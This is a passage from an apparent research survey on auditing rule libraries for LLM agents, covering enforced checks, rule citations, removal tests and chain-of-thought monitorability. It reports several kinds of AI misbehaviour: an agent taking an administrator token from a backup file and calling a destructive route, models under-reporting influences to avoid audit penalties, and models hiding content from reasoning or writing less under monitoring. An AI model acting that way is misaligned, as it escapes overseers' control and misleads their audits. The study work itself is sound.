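Reliability fell as the number of rules grew. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of success by about 0.65, lowering the log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), by 0.43. Going from 10 rules to 20 therefore reduces the odds by the same factor as going from 80 to 160.

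For example, suppose a model keeps a rule 98% of the time in a list of ten, or odds of 49 to 1. A list of 80 is three doublings longer, so the odds fall to 49 × 0.65³, or roughly 13.5 to 1, and the model keeps the rule 93% of the time. If all 80 rules are like this and are kept independently, that drop lowers the chance of keeping them all from 20% to about 0.3%. Rules late in the list did even worse, but position made almost no difference among the first eight, so there is some reason to put R1 near the top.

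The slope comes from one small, old model and a very artificial task. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, extended the measurements to seven models, most of them small, and found capacities between 10 and 36 rules, using a standard of 50% instead of 95%. The new estimate for GPT-4o mini, 36.4, is slightly lower than the old one, even though a laxer standard should allow more rules. The later analysis also separates applying a rule wrongly from losing one's place in the text, and it adjusts differently for how hard each request is. Because these choices moved the estimate so much, the capacity is useful for comparing models measured by the same method but is a poor guide to how many rules a retailer can safely write.

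The later study also counted misfires, in which a model applies a rule to a word that no rule covers. A compliance rate usually leaves out misfires because it counts only cases where the rule applies. The refund agent could comply perfectly with R1 while sending supervisors hundreds of $60 refunds that need no approval.

### Long conversations and clashing rules

Models can follow even a short list of rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. Kutomanov cites a test by Gamage (2026) in which Mistral Large 3 respected prohibitions in 73% of cases at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, while it still performed required actions every time. R1 is a prohibition, and the customers who test it often keep arguing, so a compliance rate measured in short test conversations could be much higher than the rate in theirs.

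A model cannot follow two rules that conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file with two instructions that turned out to conflict on the test tasks. One was to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The other was to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for them. Three agents left the keys out and scored about as well as they did without the file. Codex added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

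Dhuri had not planned the clash, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view of which instruction should take precedence. Codex obeyed a rule in the file that the other agents set aside. In 11 of its 36 steps it reported that all tests passed, which was true of the tests it had written. A retailer counting breaches would first have to decide whether R1 or R3 takes precedence, or the same refund would count as both compliance and a breach.

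### How R1 becomes an enforced check

For some rules the retailer can avoid relying on the model's compliance by adding an enforced check. Turning R1 into one takes five steps:

1. **Find the action.** R1 concerns money leaving the company, so the check belongs in the payment tool, not in the agent's replies.
2. **Define the terms as data.** Staff must decide whether $200 includes shipping, whether it applies to one payment or a whole order, and what record counts as a supervisor's approval.
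3. **Write the condition.** Let P be the amount already refunded on the order, a the new refund, and A the highest total that a supervisor has approved, or zero if there is none. The tool pays only if P + a ≤ max(200, A).
4. **Decide what follows a refusal.** The tool can return the reason to the agent, open a request for approval and log the attempt.
5. **Test the borderline cases.** Staff run the check on requests just inside and just outside the limit, and on ways around it.

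The last step might use these requests:

| Request | P | a | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund for the coat, no approval | $0 | $340 | $0 | Blocked |
| First half of the price | $0 | $170 | $0 | Paid |
| Second half of the price | $170 | $170 | $0 | Blocked |
| Full refund with approval | $0 | $340 | $340 | Paid |
| Refund of exactly $200 | $0 | $200 | $0 | Paid |

The check closes the loophole of two $170 payments, which R1 left open, because someone decided in the second step that the limit applies to the order. That decision is now in the program but not in R1, so a person who reads only the library won't fully understand what the agent can do. The retailer should add the decision to R1 as well.

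### Enforcement compared with advice

A tool could also run the same check and only warn the agent. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in a system that repairs software bugs. It describes a guardrail as a piece of evidence, a check on that evidence, and a constraint on what may happen next. An advisory check lacks the constraint, so the model receives the result but can carry on regardless.

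EVIACT has three guardrails. A program uses the log of the reproduced bug to confine the agent to a few suspect pieces of code. A patch must then compile before it is tested, and it must pass the tests for the reported bug before the full test suite runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system resolved 81.0% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 66.3% for a simpler agent with the same model and budget. Meng and colleagues also found that the system resolved 8.3 percentage points more issues when the checks were enforced than when the same checks were advisory.

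Some of EVIACT's success comes from redirecting the agent after a refusal. If patches keep failing the tests, the system sends the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere. This happened on about 15% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, and the system then solved about a quarter of those, adding 3.6 points. In one case without guardrails, the agent made 19 failed attempts on the wrong file until its budget ran out. For the refund agent, this suggests that a block should open a request to the supervisor rather than only return an error.

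The 8.3 points measure bugs fixed, not rules kept. A failed test helps a coding agent finish its task, whereas R1 gets in the refund agent's way, so the refund agent has more reason to disregard a warning. Enforcement is therefore more valuable for R1, but bug-repair results can't show how much more.

Dhuri tested enforcement on more restrictive rules. A gate, an ordinary program with no model in it, stood between the agents and a simulated service and refused forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate stopped every forbidden request. In a separate condition with no gate and a neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate at those boundaries. The study therefore shows that the gate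 worked, but not whether the file alone would have reduced the crossings.

Enforcing a few rules does little to raise the chance that an agent follows every rule in the library. If the retailer could enforce 20 of its 80 rules perfectly, and the agent followed each of the other 60 independently 98% of the time, about 30% of responses (0.98⁶⁰) would follow all 80, up from 20%. The retailer gains more by enforcing the few rules that would be expensive to break, even if it relies on the model to follow the rest.

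### Why R2 resists the same treatment

R2 forbids the agent to concede a claim merely because the customer is upset. A program can detect that the agent paid, and another model can estimate from the messages whether the customer was upset. But to tell whether the agent broke R2, we would need to know whether it would have refused the same claim from a calm customer, and a single conversation doesn't show that.

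The retailer can measure compliance with R2 over many cases. For example, it could give the agent 100 weak claims, each in a calm and an angry version with identical facts. If the agent concedes 5 of the calm claims and 15 of the angry ones, the angry tone probably accounts for about ten concessions. This test is useful before the retailer deploys the agent, but it doesn't identify which individual refunds the payment tool should block.

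A second language model could judge each conversation instead. Suppose it catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of sound decisions. If the agent breaks R2 in 15 of 100 conversations with upset customers, the judge will catch 12 breaches, miss 3, and wrongly flag 8 or 9 sound decisions. This might be accurate enough to choose cases for a person to review, but a flag would be a poor reason to refuse payment automatically.

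Real judges can be much worse. Kutomanov reports that Harada and colleagues had a judging model and a program each check whether responses followed ten rules. The judge found that 65.7% of responses followed all ten, while the program found that 21.3% did. The program exposed the judge's errors, but no such program exists for a rule like R2.

Another approach is to replace the rule with one that can be checked. Nepal and colleagues suggest turning "do not be overly agreeable" into a limit of one affirming clause per reply, with none in a reply that asks for a decision. They promise that someone will notice when agents break such rules, but not that agents will follow them more often. When agents fail to challenge participants, they propose having a separate model supply one counterpoint per session, with the system counting how many reach the participant.

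The retailer could similarly require a photograph or an inspected return before any refund for damage, and a payment tool can enforce that. But this is a different rule from R2. It would delay an honest customer who has no camera and refund an angry one who sends a photograph of an undamaged sleeve. Staff could report full compliance with the new rule without knowing how often the agent gives in to anger.

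### What an enforced check still depends on

A check controls only the actions that pass through it. The refund agent might be unable to pay $340 but still able to send a replacement coat, a voucher or a discount code of the same value. It might also find another way into the payment system. In Dhuri's study, an agent running on DeepSeek took an administrator's token from a backup file and used it in a request to a destructive route, but the gate blocked the request. Dhuri had mistakenly left four companies' access keys in every agent's environment, and one agent printed them all. No agent used another company's key, but the gate would not have stopped an agent from doing so.

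The agent must also be unable to change the data that the check uses. If it can write to the approvals record, or register the coat as two orders, refunds that the check should have stopped will satisfy the condition P + a ≤ max(200, A). EVIACT has a similar problem on the SWE-bench software repair tasks. A language model writes the tests that it uses to reproduce each bug, so a patch can pass the gate because the test is wrong.

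Checks can also refuse too much. Dhuri's automatic checkers searched the agents' code for bugs and raised 31 flags, all of them false alarms. If a payment check's refusals were wrong that often, staff would soon look for a way to switch it off.

Enforcement also doesn't improve the rule itself. The retailer could easily compile R3 into a program that searches each message for the word "chargeback" and pays immediately. The agent would then lose whatever tendency it had to notice false claims, and the retailer would pay every customer who knew to use the word.

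Another problem with R1 is that its check depends on a person. The payment tool can verify that a supervisor approved the $340, but not that the supervisor looked at the photographs. If supervisors approve every request within seconds, the log will show complete compliance with R1 even though the agent effectively has no limit.

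## What an agent's own account of its rules is worth

Suppose the refund agent asks a supervisor about the $340 coat and ends its report with "I applied R1." A self-report like this is the easiest audit record for a retailer to collect, and it may be the only one for rules such as R2, which no program can check. Some systems already act on such reports. ACE counts the bullets its generator marks as helpful, and *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) uses a model's rule citations to decide which rules to keep.

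### A citation is one more output

In the formula y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), y contains both the decision and the citation that is supposed to explain it. The model generates "I applied R1" like any other text, by producing likely words given its input. When R1 is in that input and fits the case, the sentence is likely whether or not R1 affected the decision. Nothing in this process requires the citation to match what the decision depended on.

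An auditor can easily check parts of the citation. The load log shows whether R1 was in the input before the decision, and comparing the decision with R1's text shows whether the two agree. But "I applied R1" also implies that the agent would have acted differently without R1, which neither check tests.

The order of events helps a little in judging whether an instruction influenced an agent. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), a study of agents' memories, gives the example of a coding agent whose memory includes an instruction to wait between repeated requests to a website. The agent reads the instruction at step 6 and adds the delay at step 7 without mentioning the instruction. If it had recorded a plan to add the delay at step 4, it already intended to do so before reading the instruction. A plan that first appears at step 6 or later can't show this, because the instruction may have prompted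 it.

### Poker hands with a checkable answer

In most of an agent's work, nobody can say exactly which decision its reasoning should have led to. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) avoids this problem with a Texas Hold'em poker simulator, in which a program computes a reference action for every decision. The program estimates the hand's equity, or chance of winning, from 500 random simulations. It compares this with the pot odds, which are the chips needed to call as a share of the pot after the call. Calling 10 chips into a pot of 50, for example, gives pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

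Wang separates two steps at which an agent's account can fail. The agent may reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or it may state one conclusion and then do something else. To measure the second failure, Wang had agents write their decision on a labelled line before acting, and compared this with a simple program that looked for phrases such as "should raise" in their reasoning. Three models played 200 hands each:

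| Model | Action contradicts decision found in free text | Action contradicts labelled decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | No usable figure | 1.4% |

The large figures mostly reflect errors by the phrase-searching program. An agent that weighs a call against a raise mentions both, and the program took the last phrase it found, often the wrong one. An auditor who searched the refund agent's reasoning in the same way could wrongly accuse it of departing from its decisions in a quarter of cases. A labelled decision line is an easy improvement, although DeepSeek-Reasoner produced one in only 62% of its responses. The poker agents also acted immediately after writing the line, whereas a refund agent that acts ten steps after stating a decision has more opportunity to depart from it.

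The first step was less reliable. In separate runs, agents wrote down their estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and their decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the reference action in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang sorted the errors that had all four lines:

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
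| Rule misapplied to plausible numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In at least 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), Haiku cited a rule by copying it out, then immediately made a decision that contradicted it. The figure for DeepSeek-Reasoner was 3.1%. In one misapplication, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167 and copied out the rule, which told it to raise. It then called, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as its reason.

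Nearly all of Haiku's misapplications (99.5%) were too cautious by the rule's standard. Wang attributes this to hedging, and telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically did reduce misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. But the rule itself may explain some of the caution, because it recommends raising with any hand that clears the threshold, and every alternative to raising is more cautious. The rule is also a crude guide to poker, so some of the overrides may have been good play. In either case, something other than the cited rule determined the decision. If the refund agent tends to end arguments quickly, its misapplications of R1 will mostly be unauthorised payments, not needless requests to supervisors.

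These checks test whether an agent's account is consistent, not whether the rule affected what the agent did. The study's closest test of this compares two prompts that asked for an action with no written reasoning, one with the rule and one without. Haiku matched the reference action 54.6% of the time with the rule and 53.1% without it. Gemini did worse with the rule and DeepSeek did somewhat better, so the rule did not reliably improve performance.

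### How often models name what influenced them

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models correctly report what influenced their answers. They asked factual questions, added a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming the information its answer depended on or writing "none". When a model gave the suggested answer, they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once in those four tries, and as not influential if it did so three or four times. They excluded cases with two matches.

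Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that it credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. A model that always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or guesses at random scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, while GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others.

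These rates show how much a citation should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor initially thinks a suggestion is equally likely to have mattered or not. After a citation from GPT-5 mini, the chance that the suggestion mattered is 71/(71 + 65), or 52%. After one from GPT-5.5, it is 55/(55 + 23), or 71%. Nobody has measured these rates for rules in a strategy library, where they could be better or worse.

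Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on the models' own responses, after correcting the "RELIED ON" line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.85–0.90. One of the trained models still erred in about one response in six, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence. Training on users' suggestions alone made the models worse at crediting other sources, so a model trained to report one kind of influence accurately may not report the influence of rules accurately. Telling untrained models exactly what the line should mean did not solve the problem.

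### Written reasoning as evidence in late 2026

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but an auditor may not find there what the final report leaves out. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could be swayed by irrelevant features of a question and not mention them in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raised the same problem for models trained to reason at length.

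Written reasoning was still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read it did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

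Both advantages are now shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

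凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of AISI's figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The previous best model AISI had tested could do this for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

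A refund decision probably takes much less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so the refund agent could weigh R1 against R3 without writing about either. An auditor who finds no mention of R3 therefore can't conclude that R3 didn't affect the decision.

A reversal is unlikely without deliberate effort, given the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training, and models with certain changes of architecture, reason better without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and training on text written by models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will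 be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers want better text prediction for its own sake, so they are likely to keep strengthening models' ability to reason without written steps, even if nobody intends to.

Training can also be designed to make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from other models. But reasoning can predict an action without naming its cause. An agent that writes "R1 applies, so I will ask a supervisor" and then asks has correctly predicted its action, even if it would have asked without R1.

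### Removing the cited rule

A citation becomes evidence when somebody tests what it implies. If the agent applied R1 in the sense that matters to an auditor, it should often decide differently when R1 is missing. The retailer can test one decision like this:

1. Restore the run to a point before the agent first read the cited rule, and replace the payment tool with a dummy that sends no money.
2. Rerun the case ten times with the rule in place.
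3. Delete the rule, along with its description in any list the agent receives, and rerun the case ten more times.
4. Compare how often the agent repeats its original decision.

The starting point matters because the agent may already have written "this needs approval under R1" in its notes. Deleting R1 after that would leave its content in the input.

Suppose the retailer tests two citations. In the case of the $340 coat, the agent asked a supervisor and cited R1. In another case, a customer with a torn $150 scarf mentioned a chargeback, and the agent refunded her at once and cited R3. The results might be:

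| Original decision | Cited rule | Repeated with the rule | Repeated without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a supervisor about the coat | R1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Refund the scarf at once | R3 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The agent's citation of R3 is supported. Removing the rule eliminates seven of the nine immediate refunds, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such tests. The citation of R1 has almost no support, because the agent nearly always asks a supervisor with or without that rule.

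Rerunning the agent with the rule in place shows whether its decision was stable to begin with. Zhou and colleagues made only four reruns, all without the rule. If an agent is equally likely to decide either way, it has a 5/16 (31%) chance of repeating its original decision at most once in four such reruns. A rule that had no effect would then appear to have caused the decision.

Changing the facts of the case is another useful check. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a paper on matching patients to clinical trials, calls a decision-maker self-faithful if changing the conditions it names as pivotal changes the decision. If the refund agent says it asked because the coat cost more than $200, it should not ask when the price is $180. This tests whether the price mattered but not whether R1 did, because a model could ask when a refund is expensive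 even without a written rule.

### When two rules do the same work

A single removal can mislead when two rules overlap, just as it can when the system prompt repeats R1's limit. Suppose the agent has also learned R4, "Refund promptly when a customer threatens to involve a bank or a consumer agency." R4 overlaps with R3, but the wording differs enough that a program looking for near-duplicates might keep both. The retailer reruns the scarf case ten times with each combination and counts the immediate refunds:

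| | R4 present | R4 removed |
|---|---|---|
| **R3 present** | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **R3 removed** | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Removing either R3 or R4 alone changes nothing. Someone who tested the rules only one at a time would therefore conclude that neither affects the refunds, although together they account for seven of the nine. If the retailer discovered that R3 was false and deleted it, the agent would pay refunds just as often.

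To catch this, the retailer can remove every loaded entry that might support the decision and then put them back one at a time. Restoring either R3 or R4 brings the refunds back to 9 of 10, so each is enough on its own, and an accurate citation would name both.

Testing every combination of loaded entries soon takes too many runs to be practical. Three entries have 2³, or 8, combinations of present and absent, while ten have 1,024, which would take 10,240 runs at ten runs each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that their tests, which change one factor at a time, can't detect interactions between factors, and that testing all combinations is not feasible on a limited budget.

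### Which rules to test

Testing only the rules the agent cites, which seems natural on a limited budget, catches false citations but misses rules the agent left out. If R3 caused a refund but the agent cited R2, removing R2 would show that the citation was wrong but wouldn't identify R3 as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues identify a further problem when a model's score depends on these tests. In their scheme, the model reports the influence of each factor as a number between 0 and 1. For each factor it checks, the auditor deducts the squared difference between the reported influence and the share of reruns in which the decision changed. That share varies by chance, so even an honest report loses points. If removing R3 truly changes the decision 70% of the time and the auditor makes three reruns, an honest report of 0.7 loses on average

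0.7 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.07

If the auditor checks only the factors that the model reports as influential, the model can avoid the loss by reporting zero for R3. When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, five commercial models almost always switched between under-reporting and honest reporting as the checking policy changed. This shows that models can respond to incentives that are explained to them, but it does not show that deployed agents already hide their rules.

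Their remedy is to choose some of the factors to check without regard to the report. A retailer that can run 20 removal tests a week could use ten for cited rules and ten for entries drawn at random from the load logs. The random tests would sometimes remove R3 from runs in which the agent had loaded and acted on it without mentioning it.

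## What people can tell from reading a library

An auditor can use removal tests to find out which rules affected a decision the agent has already made. A compliance officer who approves a library before the agent starts work needs to know what the agent will do with new customers. The officer can read R1, R2 and R3 in a few seconds. To find out how much reading them helps the officer predict the agent's behavior, someone has to test readers as well as the agent.

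### How to score a reader

Suppose the retailer picks 100 claims that nobody used to write the rules, and hides what the agent did with them. One group of staff reads the library and the claims, and another reads only the claims. Everyone predicts whether the agent paid at once, asked a supervisor or refused, and the retailer counts each group's correct predictions.

The test needs the group without the library because people can score well without reading it. If the agent paid at once on 80 of the 100 claims, someone who always forecasts "paid at once" will be right about 80. If the readers get 88 right and the other group gets 84 right from common sense, reading the library has added only four correct forecasts. The test should also include plenty of claims like the $340 coat, where R1 and R3 conflict, because nearly everyone will get the ordinary ones right.

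Agents also vary from run to run, which limits how well anyone can do. If the agent would pay a certain claim at once in 70% of runs, even the best forecaster will be wrong 30% of the time. The retailer can instead ask for a probability, p, and use the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the agent pays at once and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On this claim, a reader who answers 70% scores on average

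0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21

A reader who is certain that the agent will pay scores 0.30. People therefore get better Brier scores if they know where the agent is inconsistent.

Forecasting, also called simulation, is one of three tasks that Lage, Chen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), used to test how well people understand a system's rules. For the refund agent, the three tasks might look like this:

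| Task | Question to the reader |
|---|---|
| Simulation | A customer with a torn $340 coat mentions her bank. What will the agent do? |
| Verification | The agent paid her at once. Does that fit the library? |
| Counterfactual | Would the agent have acted differently if the coat had cost $180? |

Counterfactual questions seem to be the hardest. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants with a written explanation took an average of 114 seconds to answer a counterfactual question, 59 to answer a simulation question and 39 to judge whether an output was an error. Those with no explanation were about as fast. Counterfactual questions may take longer because the reader has to simulate the system several times. Anyone considering raising R1's limit to $300 has to answer a counterfactual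 question.

We know of no study that scores people's forecasts in this way for agents' rule files, playbooks or skills. This gap is serious because the claim that people can oversee an agent by reading its library depends on the untested assumption that they can tell from the text what the agent will do. That assumption can clearly fail. Anyone who read the career agent's prompt would have expected it to challenge participants, but Nepal and colleagues found that it hardly ever did.

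### Descriptions that people liked more than they could use

The closest evidence comes from studies in which people read descriptions of an agent's behavior. Forecasting from a description should, if anything, be easier than forecasting from a library, because an accurate description already accounts for any rules the agent ignores.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and looked for ways to describe how its play changed during training. In one method, language models summarised game records and proposed hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly turned against Germany. ACE's reflector draws lessons from trajectories in a similar way. The other method used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring features.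 The researchers applied them to a second model as it read the game records, then grouped related features into hypotheses, such as that the agent took on an imperial persona.

Three developers of the Diplomacy system rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They considered 90% of the summary-based hypotheses helpful, meaning worth exploring further, and 86% easy to apply to new examples. The figures for the grouped features were 85% and 83%.

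A second study tested whether the hypotheses helped people judge which of two short game excerpts came from later in training. The 32 participants made these judgments with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Only one of six summary-based hypotheses improved their accuracy, compared with seven of the 12 feature-based ones. The effects ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28.

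Seven out of 12 is roughly what chance would produce, since a hypothesis that made no difference would still beat the baseline about half the time. The study also had only about 15 responses per hypothesis, and its short excerpts put broad hypotheses about strategy at a disadvantage, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Telling early play from late play is also a different task from forecasting a move. Still, the results don't support the idea that descriptions experts find clear and helpful will usually help people judge correctly.

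In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), people also preferred written descriptions but did not clearly learn more from them. GPT-4 Turbo read records of 50 episodes in which a simple agent moved around a grid, looking for a key to unlock a door, and summarized the agent's habits. Experts who had watched the agents on video confirmed about 82% of the points in such summaries, counting partial matches as half. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of highlights.

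The participants then received either a written summary or a highlights video of an agent and chose which of three short clips showed the same agent. One agent went efficiently for the key, one could see only the squares next to it, and one moved at random. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions, although according to the paper's abstract, the written summaries "match or surpass" the videos. On the question about the short-sighted agent, people who read the summary were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. This is worrying for a compliance officer, who has to decide how far to trust an impression gained from reading.

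### Rebuilding a program from its description

User studies are slow and expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, tried to replace the human reader with a model. They worked with policies written as short computer programs, which researchers often call interpretable without testing whether people understand them. Their LINT score takes four steps:

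1. A language model reads the program and describes the agent's behaviour in ordinary language, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. Another model checks that the description follows those restrictions.
3. A further model, which receives the description but not the program, writes a new program from it.
4. The researchers run both programs and compare what they do.

One version of the score is the share of situations in which the two programs choose the same action:

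LINT = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π(s) = π′(s)]

Here π is the original program, π′ is the rebuilt one, and S is a set of game situations. The term in the sum is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't. When the researchers padded programs for a strategy game with useless code, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.58, as it should if the score measures how easy a program is to understand.

They then compared the score with people's answers, using 60 participants for the strategy game and 33 for Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Participants rated how interpretable each program was and tried to pick the video that showed its behaviour. The score's correlation with the ratings was 0.28 for the strategy game and 0.45 for Karel. Its correlation with correct video choices was lower, at 0.13 and 0.20. Single right-or-wrong answers are noisy, which keeps such correlations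 low, but the score is still a poor substitute for testing people.

People's ratings were also an imperfect guide to how well they understood a program. Participants rated one Karel program 4.0 out of 5 and another 2.5, but chose the right video about equally often for both (69% and 66% of the time). Some participants said they could easily rule out the wrong videos for the second program, so the test may have overstated how well they understood it.

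The retailer could adapt LINT by giving its library to a second model and scoring that model's forecasts of the agent's behavior. This would be an inexpensive way to find rules that even a model can't apply. A high score would be harder to interpret, particularly if both models came from the same developer. The second model might forecast correctly because it shares habits from training with the agent, which the retailer's staff don't have.

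### When more to read means missing more

Researchers were testing assumptions about readable models before language-model agents existed. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Its predictions were the same in every case, so any difference in participants' behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

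People who saw the formula with two features were the best at simulating the model, but they were no better at following the model when that would have helped them. The test also included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's price was much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct that price than people who couldn't.

In follow-up experiments, the result held when the researchers lowered the prices to typical American levels. It weakened when participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and it essentially disappeared when the screen showed a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout.

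A supervisor using the library to review refunds could make the same mistake, checking each decision against R1 and R2 without noticing that the receipt is for a different coat. The experiments suggest two simple precautions. The supervisor can decide what to do about a claim before seeing the agent's decision, and the system can flag unusual claims. Nobody has shown that either works for refund agents, and the participants in the experiments were members of the public, not trained reviewers.

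Lage and colleagues studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. Their rules recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Adding newly defined concepts slowed people by around 20 seconds, while making the rules longer slowed them by around 10. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had found that such changes also made people less satisfied but affected accuracy much less. So a library that defines "high-risk customer" once and uses the phrase in ten rules may be shorter than one that repeats the definition, but not necessarily quicker to read.

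In these experiments, the formula or the rules completely determined what the system would do, so a careful person could always work out the right answer. A strategy library doesn't determine what the agent will do, even if the agent tries to follow every rule.

### One rule, two readings

Supervisors can disagree about whether an agent has broken R2 because of the word "merely". Suppose a customer of ten years writes in tears about a loose button, and the agent refunds half the price. One supervisor thinks this breaks R2, because a calm customer would have received nothing. Another thinks it doesn't, because ten years of loyalty is a reason in itself. Both have read the rule correctly, and its wording doesn't settle which of them is right.

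Disagreement of this kind limits how well people can forecast. Suppose two supervisors apply R2 in their own ways and disagree about 30% of claims. If the agent can only concede or refuse, exactly one of them will be right about each disputed claim. Even if both are right about all the others, their average accuracy can't exceed

1 − 0.30/2 = 0.85

A model's interpretation of a rule can also change partway through a conversation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, and GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety. When the researchers said that some time had passed, GPT-4 released the couple on the grounds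 that holding them longer would do more harm than good. Someone who knew the three laws could hardly have predicted both decisions.

To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's list of principles for training its models, into rules. Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For one rule and one conversation, the disagreement is the entropy of the judgements:

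D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y, either "complies" or "doesn't comply". D is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because five judges who each made random mistakes in 10% of cases would fail to agree about 41% of the time even on a clear rule. The judges were also models that are now fairly old, and human readers might agree more or less often.

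Telling the judges how to read a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though not every instruction helped with every rule. Rewording a rule also reduced disagreement in a separate test, in which a single model judged each response 12 times, using a different method of legal interpretation each time. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When the researchers changed this to a ban on promoting or condoning them, average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

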